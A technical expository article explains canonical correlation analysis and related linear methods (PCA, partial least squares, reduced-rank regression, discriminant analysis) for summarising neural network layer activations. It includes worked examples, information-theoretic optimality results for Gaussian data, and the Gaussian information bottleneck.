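# Canonical correlation and related truncations for summarising learned representations

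## Background: what it means to summarise a layer

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two sets of measurements of the same objects. It finds a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as strongly as possible, and then further pairs of the same kind. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936 in "Relations Between Two Sets of Variates". A typical use in psychology is to find what two personality tests have in common.

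Researchers also apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the numbers inside a neural network. A single layer can produce thousands of them for every input, too many to inspect one by one. To reduce them, researchers choose something the numbers should be informative about, such as a label or the activity of another network, and keep only the few directions most correlated with it. The result is the canonical truncation of the layer. How good a summary it is depends on the layer's statistics and, less obviously, on what the summary is for.

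### A layer as a random vector

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, its activations, with one number per neuron. When the network is run on a set of inputs, a layer's activations form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this table the representation at that layer in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks.

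The statistical view treats the rows of this table as draws from a distribution. If we pick an input at random from some population, the layer's activations form a random vector X with d coordinates, one for each neuron. The network need not be random, because the randomness comes from the choice of input. Any claim about X is therefore relative to the population of inputs. For example, activations may vary a lot along one direction over news articles but very little along the same direction over computer code.

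The summary should preserve information about a target Y, which may be a label, a property of the input, another layer or another network. A summary is a function s that turns the d numbers of X into k numbers, with k much smaller than d. It is linear if each of the k outputs is a weighted sum of the coordinates of X. Each output's weights then define a direction in d-dimensional space, and the output is the projection of X onto that direction.

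Three quantities describe how such numbers vary. Variance is the average squared distance of a number from its mean. For example, an activation that is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half has mean 1 and variance 1. Covariance is the average product of two numbers' deviations from their means, so if a second activation always equals three times the first, their covariance is 3. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the square roots of the two variances, so it has no units and lies between −1 and 1. For these two activations it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the second were 300 times the first.

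### Information, and summaries that lose none

Correlation registers only straight-line dependence. Suppose an activation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y is its square. The correlation between them is zero, although anyone who knows the activation knows Y exactly. Mutual information registers dependence of any shape. Its definition is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures in bits how uncertain Y is, and H(Y|X) measures how uncertain it remains on average for someone who knows X. In the example the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, which is all the entropy that Y has.

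A summary s(X) is sufficient for Y if, once s(X) is known, the rest of X does not change the probability of any value of Y. For example, if the probability of a label depends only on the sum of the activations, that sum is sufficient. No summary has more information about Y than X has. This is the data processing inequality, I(s(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and the two sides are equal exactly when the summary is sufficient.

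Picking the summary with the largest I(s(X);Y) for a fixed k is not enough for neural networks, because that standard is too easy to meet. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, which predict the next piece of text from the text before it, two different prompts almost surely give different activation vectors at the last position. The distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by giving a parameter setting that separates the two prompts. It then shows that random initialisation almost surely misses the measure-zero set, and that gradient descent does not carry the parameters into it. Billions of comparisons on six language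 models found no collisions.

If distinct prompts always give distinct activation vectors at the last position, the full vector contains all the information about any label that is a function of the prompt. Every layer therefore passes a test of whether it keeps this information. A drastic summary can pass too, because a finite set of prompts gives a finite set of distinct points, and projecting them onto almost any direction keeps them distinct. One real number, read to unlimited precision, would then be a sufficient summary of thousands of activations, but it would have no practical use.

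*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, as a caveat to its own extension of the proof, that real activations have limited precision. Once rounding or noise affects the projection, nearby points become indistinguishable and a single number is no longer enough in general. Mutual information is then a meaningful measure again, but only relative to an assumption about the noise. It also does not specify who or what could extract the information.

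### Truncation by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common linear summary, does not use a target. It subtracts the mean from each activation and finds the direction along which the projection of X has the largest variance. Each later direction has the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of X, the d-by-d table of covariances between all pairs of activations, and the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d along them are its eigenvalues. Keeping the first k directions retains a share (λ₁ + … + λ_k)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance, and no other k directions allow a linear reconstruction of X with a smaller average squared error.

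*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, traces the use of PCA in this field back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow them word by word through a sentence.

PCA reconstructs the activations at least as well as any other linear summary of the same size, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary keeps information about Y, because the calculation doesn't use Y. Multiplying one activation by ten will make PCA give more weight to it, while dividing it by ten may make PCA drop it. Neither change affects the activation's information about Y, and the next layer's weights could compensate for either without changing the output.

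Trained networks can represent features they use equally at very different scales. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two features of a string of binary inputs, one easy and linear, the other hard and highly nonlinear. The network got both right on all held-out examples. In the layer just before the output, where both features need only the same simple linear classification, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the leading principal components separates the inputs cleanly by the easy feature but shows almost nothing of the hard one. The gap is partly due to the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which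 reported the original experiments, notes that this is a problem for research on both brains and networks, because the most interesting signals might be in the low-variance components.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, produced a sharper case by simulation. They drew random points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network. With untrained, random weights and about a hundred hidden units, a linear fit to the network's features recovered the coordinates almost perfectly. But in the untrained network with 1,024 units, the top two principal components carried only about 14% and 12% of the variance, and plotting them showed the square folded over on itself. After training with a strong penalty on large weights, the top two components carried 99.57%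 of the variance and reproduced the square. A linear fit to all the features therefore did not distinguish the two networks, even though a two-component PCA summary would have preserved the square only in the trained one.

Variance still carries some information. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many components of a representation are simply noise, and that all but two dimensions in their small network must ultimately be irrelevant to the output. Weighting every direction equally would therefore introduce a new bias, so an analysis needs some other criterion for ranking directions. CCA equalises the variances and ranks directions by their correlation with the target, so its usefulness depends on choosing the right target and on correlation being the right measure of dependence.

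### Three things "capture" can mean

A claim that ten directions capture what a layer encodes about Y could be about information, meaning that the layer's coordinates along those directions keep all, or nearly all, of its information about Y. It could be about readability, meaning that a simple linear model can still recover Y from the ten coordinates. Or it could be about function, meaning that the network still performs its task when the ten coordinates replace the whole layer.

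Readability has a precise form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the observation that encrypted messages have high mutual information with the plans they conceal, which is little comfort to someone without the key. The remedy is to fix in advance a family V of predictors that the reader may use. In the notation of Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the usable information is

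I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it is the information a linear probe can extract, a probe being a simple model trained to read a property from activations.

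*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites considerable evidence that richer probes find information that linear ones miss. But it also warns that a probe able to fit any function may succeed because of its own power, regardless of the representation. One check, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. The choice of V is therefore part of any claim about what a representation contains, and a linear V is a convention with good practical reasons behind it.

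A toy layer shows how much the three claims can differ. The layer has three activations, A, B and C. A and B are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. C and the target Y both equal the product of A and B. The rest of the network outputs Y by computing |A + B| − 1, which always equals that product, and gives C no weight.

A summary that keeps A and B and discards C has the full bit of information about Y, and the network still works perfectly on it. But A and B are each uncorrelated with Y, so the best linear predictor is a constant and the linearly usable information is zero. A summary that keeps only C also has the full bit, and it is trivial to read because C equals Y. But when the network runs on C with A and B held at their average value of zero, it outputs −1 for every input and is wrong half of the time.

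A summary can also preserve a layer's function while losing information. If the target becomes A and the network stays the same, the single number A + B is all the network needs from the layer. But when A and B have opposite signs, the sum is zero and A could be either value, so this summary loses half of the bit about A. The converse is common in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites findings that language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. A probe will find such a property, though the network may never use it.

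The functional claim is also incomplete without a rule for putting the summary back into the network. When C was the summary, the problem came from filling in A and B with averages. If we instead set A to 1 and B to C, the network computes |1 + C| − 1, which equals C, the right answer on every input. Almudévar and Ortega prove a general version of this. If the translation from summary to layer can be any function, and the rest of the network makes the best possible use of what it receives, then the replacement works without loss exactly when the summary has all the layer's information about Y. The functional test is therefore equivalent to the informational one when the translation is unrestricted. It tests something different only when the translation is simple, as when researchers replace a layer with a linear reconstruction from a few directions.

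The toy layer also shows a weakness of correlation. If C is removed and the target is again the product of A and B, the sum A + B is a linear summary with one output that determines the target completely. But its correlation with the product is zero, as is that of every other linear direction, so a method that ranks directions by correlation has no basis for choosing it. If A and B are instead independent and normally distributed, and Y is the sign of their product, no single linear direction contains the full bit of information about Y, although the product, also a single number, does.

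We want to know when a few linear directions, ranked by correlation, keep a layer's information about its target, and when a nonlinear summary with the same number of outputs would keep more.

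## How the most correlated directions are found

Suppose a layer X has d activations, a target Y has m coordinates, and every one of these numbers has mean zero. A list of weights a turns the layer into one number, aᵀX, and a list of weights b turns the target into another, bᵀY. CCA chooses the weights to maximise the correlation between the two,

ρ = aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_X a · bᵀΣ_Y b),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of X and Y. Σ_XY is their cross-covariance, the d-by-m table of covariances between each activation and each coordinate of the target, and Σ_YX is the same table with rows and columns swapped.

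Multiplying a by ten multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by ten, so only the direction of a matters, and the same goes for b. We can therefore require both projections to have variance 1 and maximise the top alone. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, follow Hotelling in solving this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for maximising under constraints. The best pair satisfies

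Σ_XY b = ρ Σ_X a  and  Σ_YX a = ρ Σ_Y b.

The weights Σ_X⁻¹Σ_XY b are the ones that least-squares regression would use to predict bᵀY from the layer. The first equation therefore means that ρ·aᵀX is the best linear prediction of bᵀY from X, and the second means the same with the roles swapped. Substituting the second equation into the first leaves an equation for a alone:

Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_XY Σ_Y⁻¹ Σ_YX a = ρ² a.

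The solutions are the eigenvectors of a product of four matrices. It is hard to see what this product does, but whitening makes it much clearer.

### The computation, step by step

1. Centre the data by subtracting its mean from each activation and each coordinate of the target.
2. Whiten each side separately: X̃ = Σ_X^(−1/2) X and Ỹ = Σ_Y^(−1/2) Y.
3. Compute the cross-covariance of the whitened variables, M = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2).
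4. Take its singular value decomposition, M = U D Vᵀ.
5. Read the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … off the diagonal of D, and the whitened directions uᵢ and vᵢ off the columns of U and V.
6. Map the directions back to the original coordinates: aᵢ = Σ_X^(−1/2) uᵢ and bᵢ = Σ_Y^(−1/2) vᵢ.
7. Keep the first k projections of the layer, s(X) = (a₁ᵀX, …, a_kᵀX).

The matrix Σ_X^(−1/2) in the second step comes straight from PCA. It rotates the layer to its principal components, divides each component by the square root of its variance, and rotates back. A component with variance 100 shrinks by a factor of ten, and one with variance 0.01 grows by a factor of ten. Afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. (The procedure assumes that no direction has variance exactly zero, since it would then divide by zero.)

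In whitened coordinates the projection onto any direction u of length 1 has variance 1, so the correlation between uᵀX̃ and vᵀỸ is simply uᵀMv. The singular value decomposition splits M into a sum,

M = ρ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ρ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the u's are at right angles to each other and so are the v's. For any other pair of directions, uᵀMv is ρ₁ times one number plus ρ₂ times another and so on, and the sizes of those numbers cannot add up to more than 1. The result therefore cannot exceed ρ₁, and it reaches ρ₁ when u = u₁ and v = v₁. If we then insist on projections that are uncorrelated with the first pair, the same argument gives ρ₂, and so on down the list. As Hotelling showed, we can always choose the projections so that each one correlates with its partner on the other side and with nothing else. What began as a d-by-m table of covariances is now a short list of numbers.

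We can also find all k directions at once. *SCoCCA* (2026), which uses CCA to break multimodal representations into sparse concepts, formulates this as choosing two matrices A and B, each with k perpendicular columns of length 1, to maximise the trace of AᵀMB (the sum of its diagonal entries). The maximum is ρ₁ + … + ρ_k. But Karakasis and Saad point out that applying the same rotation to both sets of directions leaves this total unchanged. The problem therefore determines the k-dimensional space to keep but not the axes within it, which the singular value decomposition selects and orders. This hardly matters for a summary, because a rotated set of k numbers carries the same information, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to interpret the third canonical direction as a concept. When two correlations are equal, even the decomposition leaves their axes undetermined. The signs are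 also arbitrary, and *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) warns that different implementations may return different signs.

The whitened directions uᵢ are at right angles, but the weight vectors aᵢ generally are not, because mapping back from the whitened space distorts the angles. The projections aᵢᵀX are still uncorrelated. Although aᵢ is used to compute a projection from the layer, the direction for putting that projection back is Σ_X aᵢ, because the best linear reconstruction of X from aᵢᵀX moves along it. This direction can be quite different from aᵢ.

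With data from n inputs, the canonical correlations can be found without computing covariances. Let X and Y now stand for the centred data tables, with one row per input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) replaces each table with an orthonormal basis for its columns, for example Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. Hotelling's paper already included a geometric interpretation. Each neuron's activations on the n inputs are a point in n-dimensional space, and the weighted sums of all the neurons fill a flat subspace. The weighted sums of the target coordinates fill another. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, so a correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. A correlation of 1 means that the subspaces share a line, so some weighted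 sum of activations equals some weighted sum of target coordinates on every input.

### Why the smaller side limits the number of modes

The d × m matrix M has at most min(d, m) non-zero singular values. Hotelling's data had two reading scores and two arithmetic scores for each schoolchild, so there were at most two modes. With a layer of 4,096 activations and a target with ten coordinates, there are at most ten modes.

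Each new mode needs a projection of Y that is uncorrelated with all the earlier projections. A target with ten coordinates has none left after ten modes, because every weighted sum of its coordinates is already a weighted sum of the ten projections. The other 4,086 dimensions of the whitened layer have zero correlation with everything in Y. They may still carry nonlinear information about Y, as the activations A and B did about their product, but they don't improve linear predictions of Y.

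If the target is a single number, there is only one mode. M is then a single column, and the weights a are proportional to Σ_X⁻¹Σ_XY, the coefficients of ordinary linear regression. The squared correlation is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains, and the canonical truncation is the output of a linear probe trained by least squares. The choice of k matters only when the target has multiple coordinates, for example when it is another layer.

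### Why linear changes of coordinates make no difference

CCA finds the same projections, with the same correlations, if X is replaced by AX, where A is any invertible matrix. A might rotate the layer, stretch it, or mix its neurons together, but every weighted sum of the old activations is also a weighted sum of the new ones, and vice versa. Since CCA searches over weighted sums and compares them only by correlation, only the weights change, from a to (Aᵀ)⁻¹a. The same is true of any invertible linear map of Y. Karakasis and Saad prove this from the matrix M, which becomes O₁MO₂ᵀ, where O₁ and O₂ are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections) and so leave the singular values unchanged. Borga, Landelius and Knutsson add in *A Unified Approach to PCA, PLS, MLR and CCA* that shifting the origin has no effect either, because covariances don't depend on it.

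PCA lacks this property, as its sensitivity to the scale of a single activation showed. The argument for wanting the property in a neural network is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible A, just as they can for a rescaling.

Kornblith and colleagues set out this argument but reject its conclusion for scores of how similar two networks are, mainly because linear transformations differ in how they affect training. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. They also find that networks trained from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, develop similar large principal components, so scale appears to be a consistent property of what networks learn. An invariant score ignores scale, so it cannot distinguish two networks that match only in their largest components from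 two that match only in their smallest. They also prove that such scores become useless when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, though that problem comes from having too few inputs.

These are good objections to a similarity score, which is meant to compare whole representations. They matter less for a summary meant to keep information about a given target, because rescaling an activation does not change the information it carries about that target. However, the invariance is justified only if whoever uses the summary can read a tiny variation as accurately as a large one.

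### When the target is a class label

A class label needs a numerical code before CCA can use it. The usual code gives Y one coordinate per class, equal to 1 for the input's own class and 0 for the rest. These coordinates always add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and with C classes Y varies in only C − 1 dimensions. Σ_Y therefore has no inverse, but we can drop one coordinate or use a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only along the directions where Y varies. Either way, there are at most C − 1 modes.

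In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) uses CCA with targets of this kind to measure how strongly each layer of a speech model correlates with the identity of the phone (a basic speech sound) or word in a segment of audio. With 40 phone classes, for example, no layer could have more than 39 modes, however wide it was.

The directions that CCA finds for class labels are those of an older-looking method, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions along which the class means are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. To see this, write μ_c for the mean activations of class c and μ for the overall mean. The product Σ_XYΣ_Y⁻¹Σ_YX in the CCA equation becomes the between-class covariance Σ_B, the average of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over classes, weighted by how common each class is. The rest of the layer's covariance is the average covariance within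 classes, Σ_W, so Σ_X = Σ_B + Σ_W. The CCA equation then reads Σ_B a = ρ²(Σ_B + Σ_W)a, and rearranging it gives

Σ_W⁻¹ Σ_B a = [ρ² / (1 − ρ²)] a.

The same eigenvalue problem defines discriminant analysis for several classes and gives its C − 1 directions, as *GO-LDA* (2023) describes. Both methods rank the directions in the same order, since ρ²/(1 − ρ²) grows with ρ. Ronald Fisher published his discriminant in 1936, the same year as Hotelling's paper, and *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) notes that Fisher worked without canonical variates. Maurice Bartlett proved the two methods equivalent in 1938, according to *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval* (2020).

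That last paper also makes practical use of the difference between the two scales. A discriminant eigenvalue can grow without limit as classes move apart, so a network trained to increase these eigenvalues tends to make one very large and leave the rest near zero. A squared canonical correlation cannot exceed 1, so once one direction separates its classes well, a network trained on correlations can improve its score only by separating classes along other directions.

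With two classes there is a single direction. Σ_B is then a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ, so Σ_B a points along μ₁ − μ₀ whatever a is, and the solution is

a ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance within classes. Using the total covariance Σ_X instead changes only the length of a.

The inverse covariance in this formula can change the direction considerably. Suppose an activation h₂ is noise with variance 4, and another activation h₁ is the same noise plus independent noise with variance 1, plus 2 if the input belongs to class 1. The class means differ only in h₁, and h₂ has no correlation with the label, so a ranking of single activations would discard h₂. But Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) is (2, −2), so the canonical direction is h₁ − h₂. Subtracting h₂ cancels the shared noise, which reduces the standard deviation within a class from about 2.2 to 1 and leaves the class means 2 apart. If the classes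 are equally common, the correlation with the label rises from 0.41 to 0.71.

CCA can sometimes find discriminant directions without labels. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) considers two sets of measurements of the same objects and assumes that every class has the same within-class covariance. If class membership is the only thing that relates the two sets, the canonical directions between them coincide with the discriminant directions of each set. For neural networks, this would mean that comparing two layers from different networks could reveal the class structure in both. But this is a strong condition. If the sets also share factors unrelated to class, the discriminant directions are only some of the canonical directions, and the correlations alone are not enough to identify them.

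### Four methods that differ in what they whiten

Leaving out one or both of the whitening steps turns CCA into other well-known methods. The version of partial least squares (PLS) relevant here whitens neither side and takes the singular vectors of the raw cross-covariance Σ_XY. (Other related algorithms, also called PLS, extract directions one at a time.) These singular vectors are the unit-length directions whose projections have the largest covariance. Since covariance is correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, PLS favours directions that vary a lot in X and in Y, even if they correlate only moderately.

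Reduced-rank regression whitens X but not Y, and takes the singular vectors of Σ_X^(−1/2)Σ_XY. The top k singular vectors on the X side give the k linear combinations of X that let a linear predictor estimate Y with the smallest average squared error. Each squared singular value is the variance in Y that the corresponding direction explains. *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) derives reduced-rank regression in this way, and gets CCA by whitening both variables.

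Borga and colleagues show that all these methods, and PCA, solve equations of the form Aw = λBw with different matrices A and B. The methods' names vary between fields, which can hide this connection. In *Regression-Based Methods for Finding Coupled Patterns*, written for climate scientists, Tippett, DelSole and colleagues (2008) call the covariance-maximising method "maximum covariance analysis" and the method that maximises explained variance "redundancy analysis".

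PCA is equivalent to reduced-rank regression with the layer X as its own target, since the best k numbers for predicting X from X are its first k principal components. PCA therefore applies when we want to preserve the layer itself, in its own units. CCA can't rank directions in this case, because every projection of X correlates perfectly with itself and all the canonical correlations are 1.

CCA is also a form of reduced-rank regression. *Supervised Multivariate Learning with Simultaneous Feature Auto-grouping and Dimension Reduction* (2021) proves that CCA minimises squared error after weighting the errors by the inverse of Y's covariance, so an error of a given size counts more along a direction in which the target varies little. When the target is a single number, this weighting has no effect, and CCA agrees with ordinary reduced-rank regression. PLS still differs from both. For a binary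 label it gives the plain difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, and in the example with h₁ and h₂ it would keep h₁ and its noise.

### One layer, four methods, two answers

A small example shows what is at stake. A layer has two independent activations, x₁ with variance 100 and x₂ with variance 1. The target has two coordinates:

Y₁ = 0.2·x₁ + noise of variance 12,
Y₂ = x₂ + noise of variance 1,

where the two noises are independent of each other and of the layer. Y₁ has variance 0.04 × 100 + 12 = 16, and Y₂ has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of x₁ with Y₁ is 0.2 × 100 = 20, that of x₂ with Y₂ is 1, and the other two covariances are zero.

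The correlations are 20/(10 × 4) = 0.5 for x₁ and 1/(1 × √2) ≈ 0.707 for x₂. Because the matrices are all diagonal, whitening only rescales the coordinates, and keeping just one direction means keeping either x₁ or x₂ under every method.

| Method | What it whitens | What it ranks by | x₁ | x₂ | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | nothing (ignores Y) | variance | 100 | 1 | x₁ |
| Partial least squares | nothing | covariance with Y | 20 | 1 | x₁ |
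| Reduced-rank regression | X | variance explained in Y | 4 | 1 | x₁ |
| CCA | X and Y | correlation with Y | 0.5 | 0.707 | x₂ |

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, a projection with correlation ρ carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits about Y, which is 0.21 bits for x₁ and 0.5 bits for x₂. Three of the four methods keep x₁, even though it carries less than half as much information about Y as x₂.

Changing the units shows that they do so for different reasons. If we divide x₁ by 100, PCA and PLS both switch to x₂, although the relationship between the layer and the target has not changed. Reduced-rank regression does not switch, because it whitens X, but it does switch if we divide Y₁ by 4, since x₁ then explains only 0.25 units of variance, compared with 1 for x₂. CCA keeps x₂ in every case.

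Reduced-rank regression is still the better choice when we care about squared error in the target's own units. The total variance of Y is 18. Predicting Y from x₁ leaves an average squared error of 14, while predicting it from x₂ leaves 17, so CCA picks the worse predictor by this measure. This measure could be the right one when Y is another layer and we want to reconstruct its activations closely enough for the rest of the network to run on them. But if the rest of the network multiplies Y₂ by ten before using it, errors in Y₂ count a hundred times as much, and x₂ becomes the better choice for reconstruction as well.

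PLS is harder to justify on principle. Borga and colleagues consider it a better basis for regression than PCA, because a linear relation is easier to find along directions of high covariance, but neither method minimises the squared error. They also remark that some users of PLS first scale every variable to variance 1, which suggests that they want to maximise correlation and should use CCA. In our example, this scaling would make PLS choose x₂. But scaling is not enough in general, because it doesn't remove the correlations among the activations, which hid the signal in h₁. PLS is useful in practice because it never divides by a variance, and small variances are hard to estimate from limited data.

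CCA is the right choice when the units of Y are arbitrary, or when we care about how much the summary reveals about the target rather than how large the errors are. But it depends on small variations in the layer being readable. Suppose that rounding, or some later step, adds independent noise with variance 2 to both activations. The correlation of x₁ with Y₁ falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, while that of x₂ with Y₂ falls from 0.707 to 0.408, so x₁ becomes the more informative activation. CCA would keep x₁ if we ran it on the noisy activations, but it would still keep x₂ if we ran it on the clean ones.

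## Why the truncation is optimal for Gaussian data

X and Y are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of their coordinates is normally distributed. Their means and covariances then determine the whole joint distribution, so two groups of coordinates with no covariance between them are independent, which need not hold for other distributions. CCA chooses coordinates in which the layer and the target covary only within each canonical mode, so for Gaussian data they also depend on each other only within each mode.

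### Splitting two vectors into independent pairs

Let sᵢ = aᵢᵀX be the layer's projection in mode i and tᵢ = bᵢᵀY the target's. If we extend the canonical directions to a full set, d in the layer and m in the target, we can recover X linearly from the s's and Y from the t's. As before, every projection has variance 1 and correlates only with its partner. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the pairs (s₁, t₁), (s₂, t₂) and so on are therefore independent of one another, and any projection without a partner is independent of all the others.

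Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable, as Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, notes, so I(X;Y) equals the information between the s's and the t's. Information also adds up over independent pairs, which leaves only a single pair to work out. Within a pair, tᵢ is ρᵢsᵢ plus independent noise of variance 1 − ρᵢ². A normal variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v). The variance of tᵢ is 1 for someone who doesn't know sᵢ and 1 − ρᵢ² for someone who does, so knowing sᵢ lowers the entropy by −½ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²) bits. Adding up the modes gives

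I(X;Y) = −½ Σᵢ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, write the same quantity as −½ ln |Σ_X|Y Σ_X⁻¹|, using natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. Here Σ_X|Y = Σ_X − Σ_XYΣ_Y⁻¹Σ_YX is the layer's conditional covariance given Y. The eigenvalues of Σ_X|Y Σ_X⁻¹ are λᵢ = 1 − ρᵢ², and the determinant is their product. Each λᵢ is the share of the variance of sᵢ that the target does not explain.

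Suppose a layer and a target have three canonical correlations, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The corresponding modes carry 1.198, 0.322 and 0.029 bits, or 1.549 bits in total. Keeping only the first mode therefore preserves 77% of the information, and keeping the first two preserves 98%.

The first correlation is one and a half times the second, but its mode carries almost four times as much information. A mode with small ρ carries about 0.72ρ² bits, and the information grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. A mode with a correlation of 0.99 carries 2.83 bits, and one with a correlation of exactly 1 carries infinitely many, because one real number then determines another to unlimited precision.

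### Which directions are enough, and which are best

If only r of the canonical correlations are above zero, s₁, …, s_r are a sufficient summary of the layer. The remaining s's are independent of the target and of the first r, so knowing them doesn't change the probability of any value of Y. In the earlier example of 4,096 activations and a ten-coordinate target, if the data are Gaussian, the 4,086 dimensions uncorrelated with the target carry no information about it.

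With fewer than r directions we have to lose some information, and the canonical truncation loses the least. Binucci, Banelli and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunistic Information-Bottleneck for Goal-oriented Feature Extraction and Communication*, state that projecting on the canonical directions is the best linear choice for a fixed number of outputs. However, they only look for points where the derivative of the information is zero. Any k canonical directions satisfy that condition, including the k weakest, so we need another argument to show that the k strongest are best.

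Any k directions in the layer can be treated as k perpendicular directions in the whitened layer, spanning a subspace W, because whitening and rotating the k projections doesn't change their information about the target. For a unit vector u in the whitened layer, the highest correlation with any projection of the target is the length of Mᵀu, where M is the whitened cross-covariance. The i-th canonical correlation is the largest c for which there is an i-dimensional subspace in which every direction reaches a correlation of at least c.

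This search covers every i-dimensional subspace for the whole layer but only those inside W for the summary, so it can't find a larger c for the summary. The i-th canonical correlation between the summary and the target is therefore at most ρᵢ, for every i up to k. Since the summary and the target are also jointly Gaussian, the information formula applies to them, and none of its k terms can exceed the corresponding term for the top k modes.

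In the example, a whitened direction halfway between the first two canonical directions has a maximum correlation of 0.765 with any direction in the target. It carries 0.63 bits, about half as much as the first canonical direction and less than the average of the first two.

The theorem identifies the best k directions but doesn't guarantee that a small k is enough. If a layer had one mode with correlation 0.9 and a hundred with correlation 0.2, the top direction would still be the best single direction, but it would keep only 29% of the information. We need the whole list of correlations to know whether a truncation keeps enough of the information.

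The theorem also compares only linear summaries. A nonlinear function can encode a whole layer in one real number of unlimited precision, so a comparison with nonlinear summaries is meaningful only if we limit the number of bits in the summary, either in addition to the number of outputs or instead of it.

### Limiting bits instead of directions

The information bottleneck is the problem of compressing X into a summary Z that contains few bits about X but many about Y. It has the form

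minimise I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y),

where the minimum is over all ways of producing Z from X, including nonlinear and random ones. The trade-off parameter β is the number of bits about the layer we are willing to spend on one more bit about the target. If β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty, because no summary has more information about the target than about the layer.

This problem is usually hard to solve, but Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved it exactly for jointly Gaussian X and Y. The best summary is a noisy linear projection on canonical directions,

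zᵢ = αᵢsᵢ + ξᵢ,

where the ξᵢ are independent normal noises with variance 1. The noise is what keeps the number of bits finite, since a projection read without noise has infinitely many bits about a continuous X. The weights are

αᵢ = √[(βρᵢ² − 1) / (1 − ρᵢ²)] if β > 1/ρᵢ², and αᵢ = 0 otherwise.

A single mode is enough to see where the threshold comes from, because the modes contribute separately. The output zᵢ has ½ log₂(1 + αᵢ²) bits about the layer and

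½ log₂[(1 + αᵢ²) / (1 + (1 − ρᵢ²)αᵢ²)]

bits about the target. When αᵢ is tiny, the second number is ρᵢ² times the first. A mode with correlation 0.6 therefore starts by returning 0.36 bits about the target for each bit about the layer, and its return falls as αᵢ grows. Spending anything on this mode is worthwhile only if β is above 1/0.36. Setting the derivative of the trade-off to zero then gives the weight above.

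In the example, the three modes enter when β passes 1.23, 2.78 and 25.

| β | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | Bits about the layer | Bits about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 4.01 | 1.12 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 11.07 | 3.91 | 0.46 | 5.63 | 1.48 |

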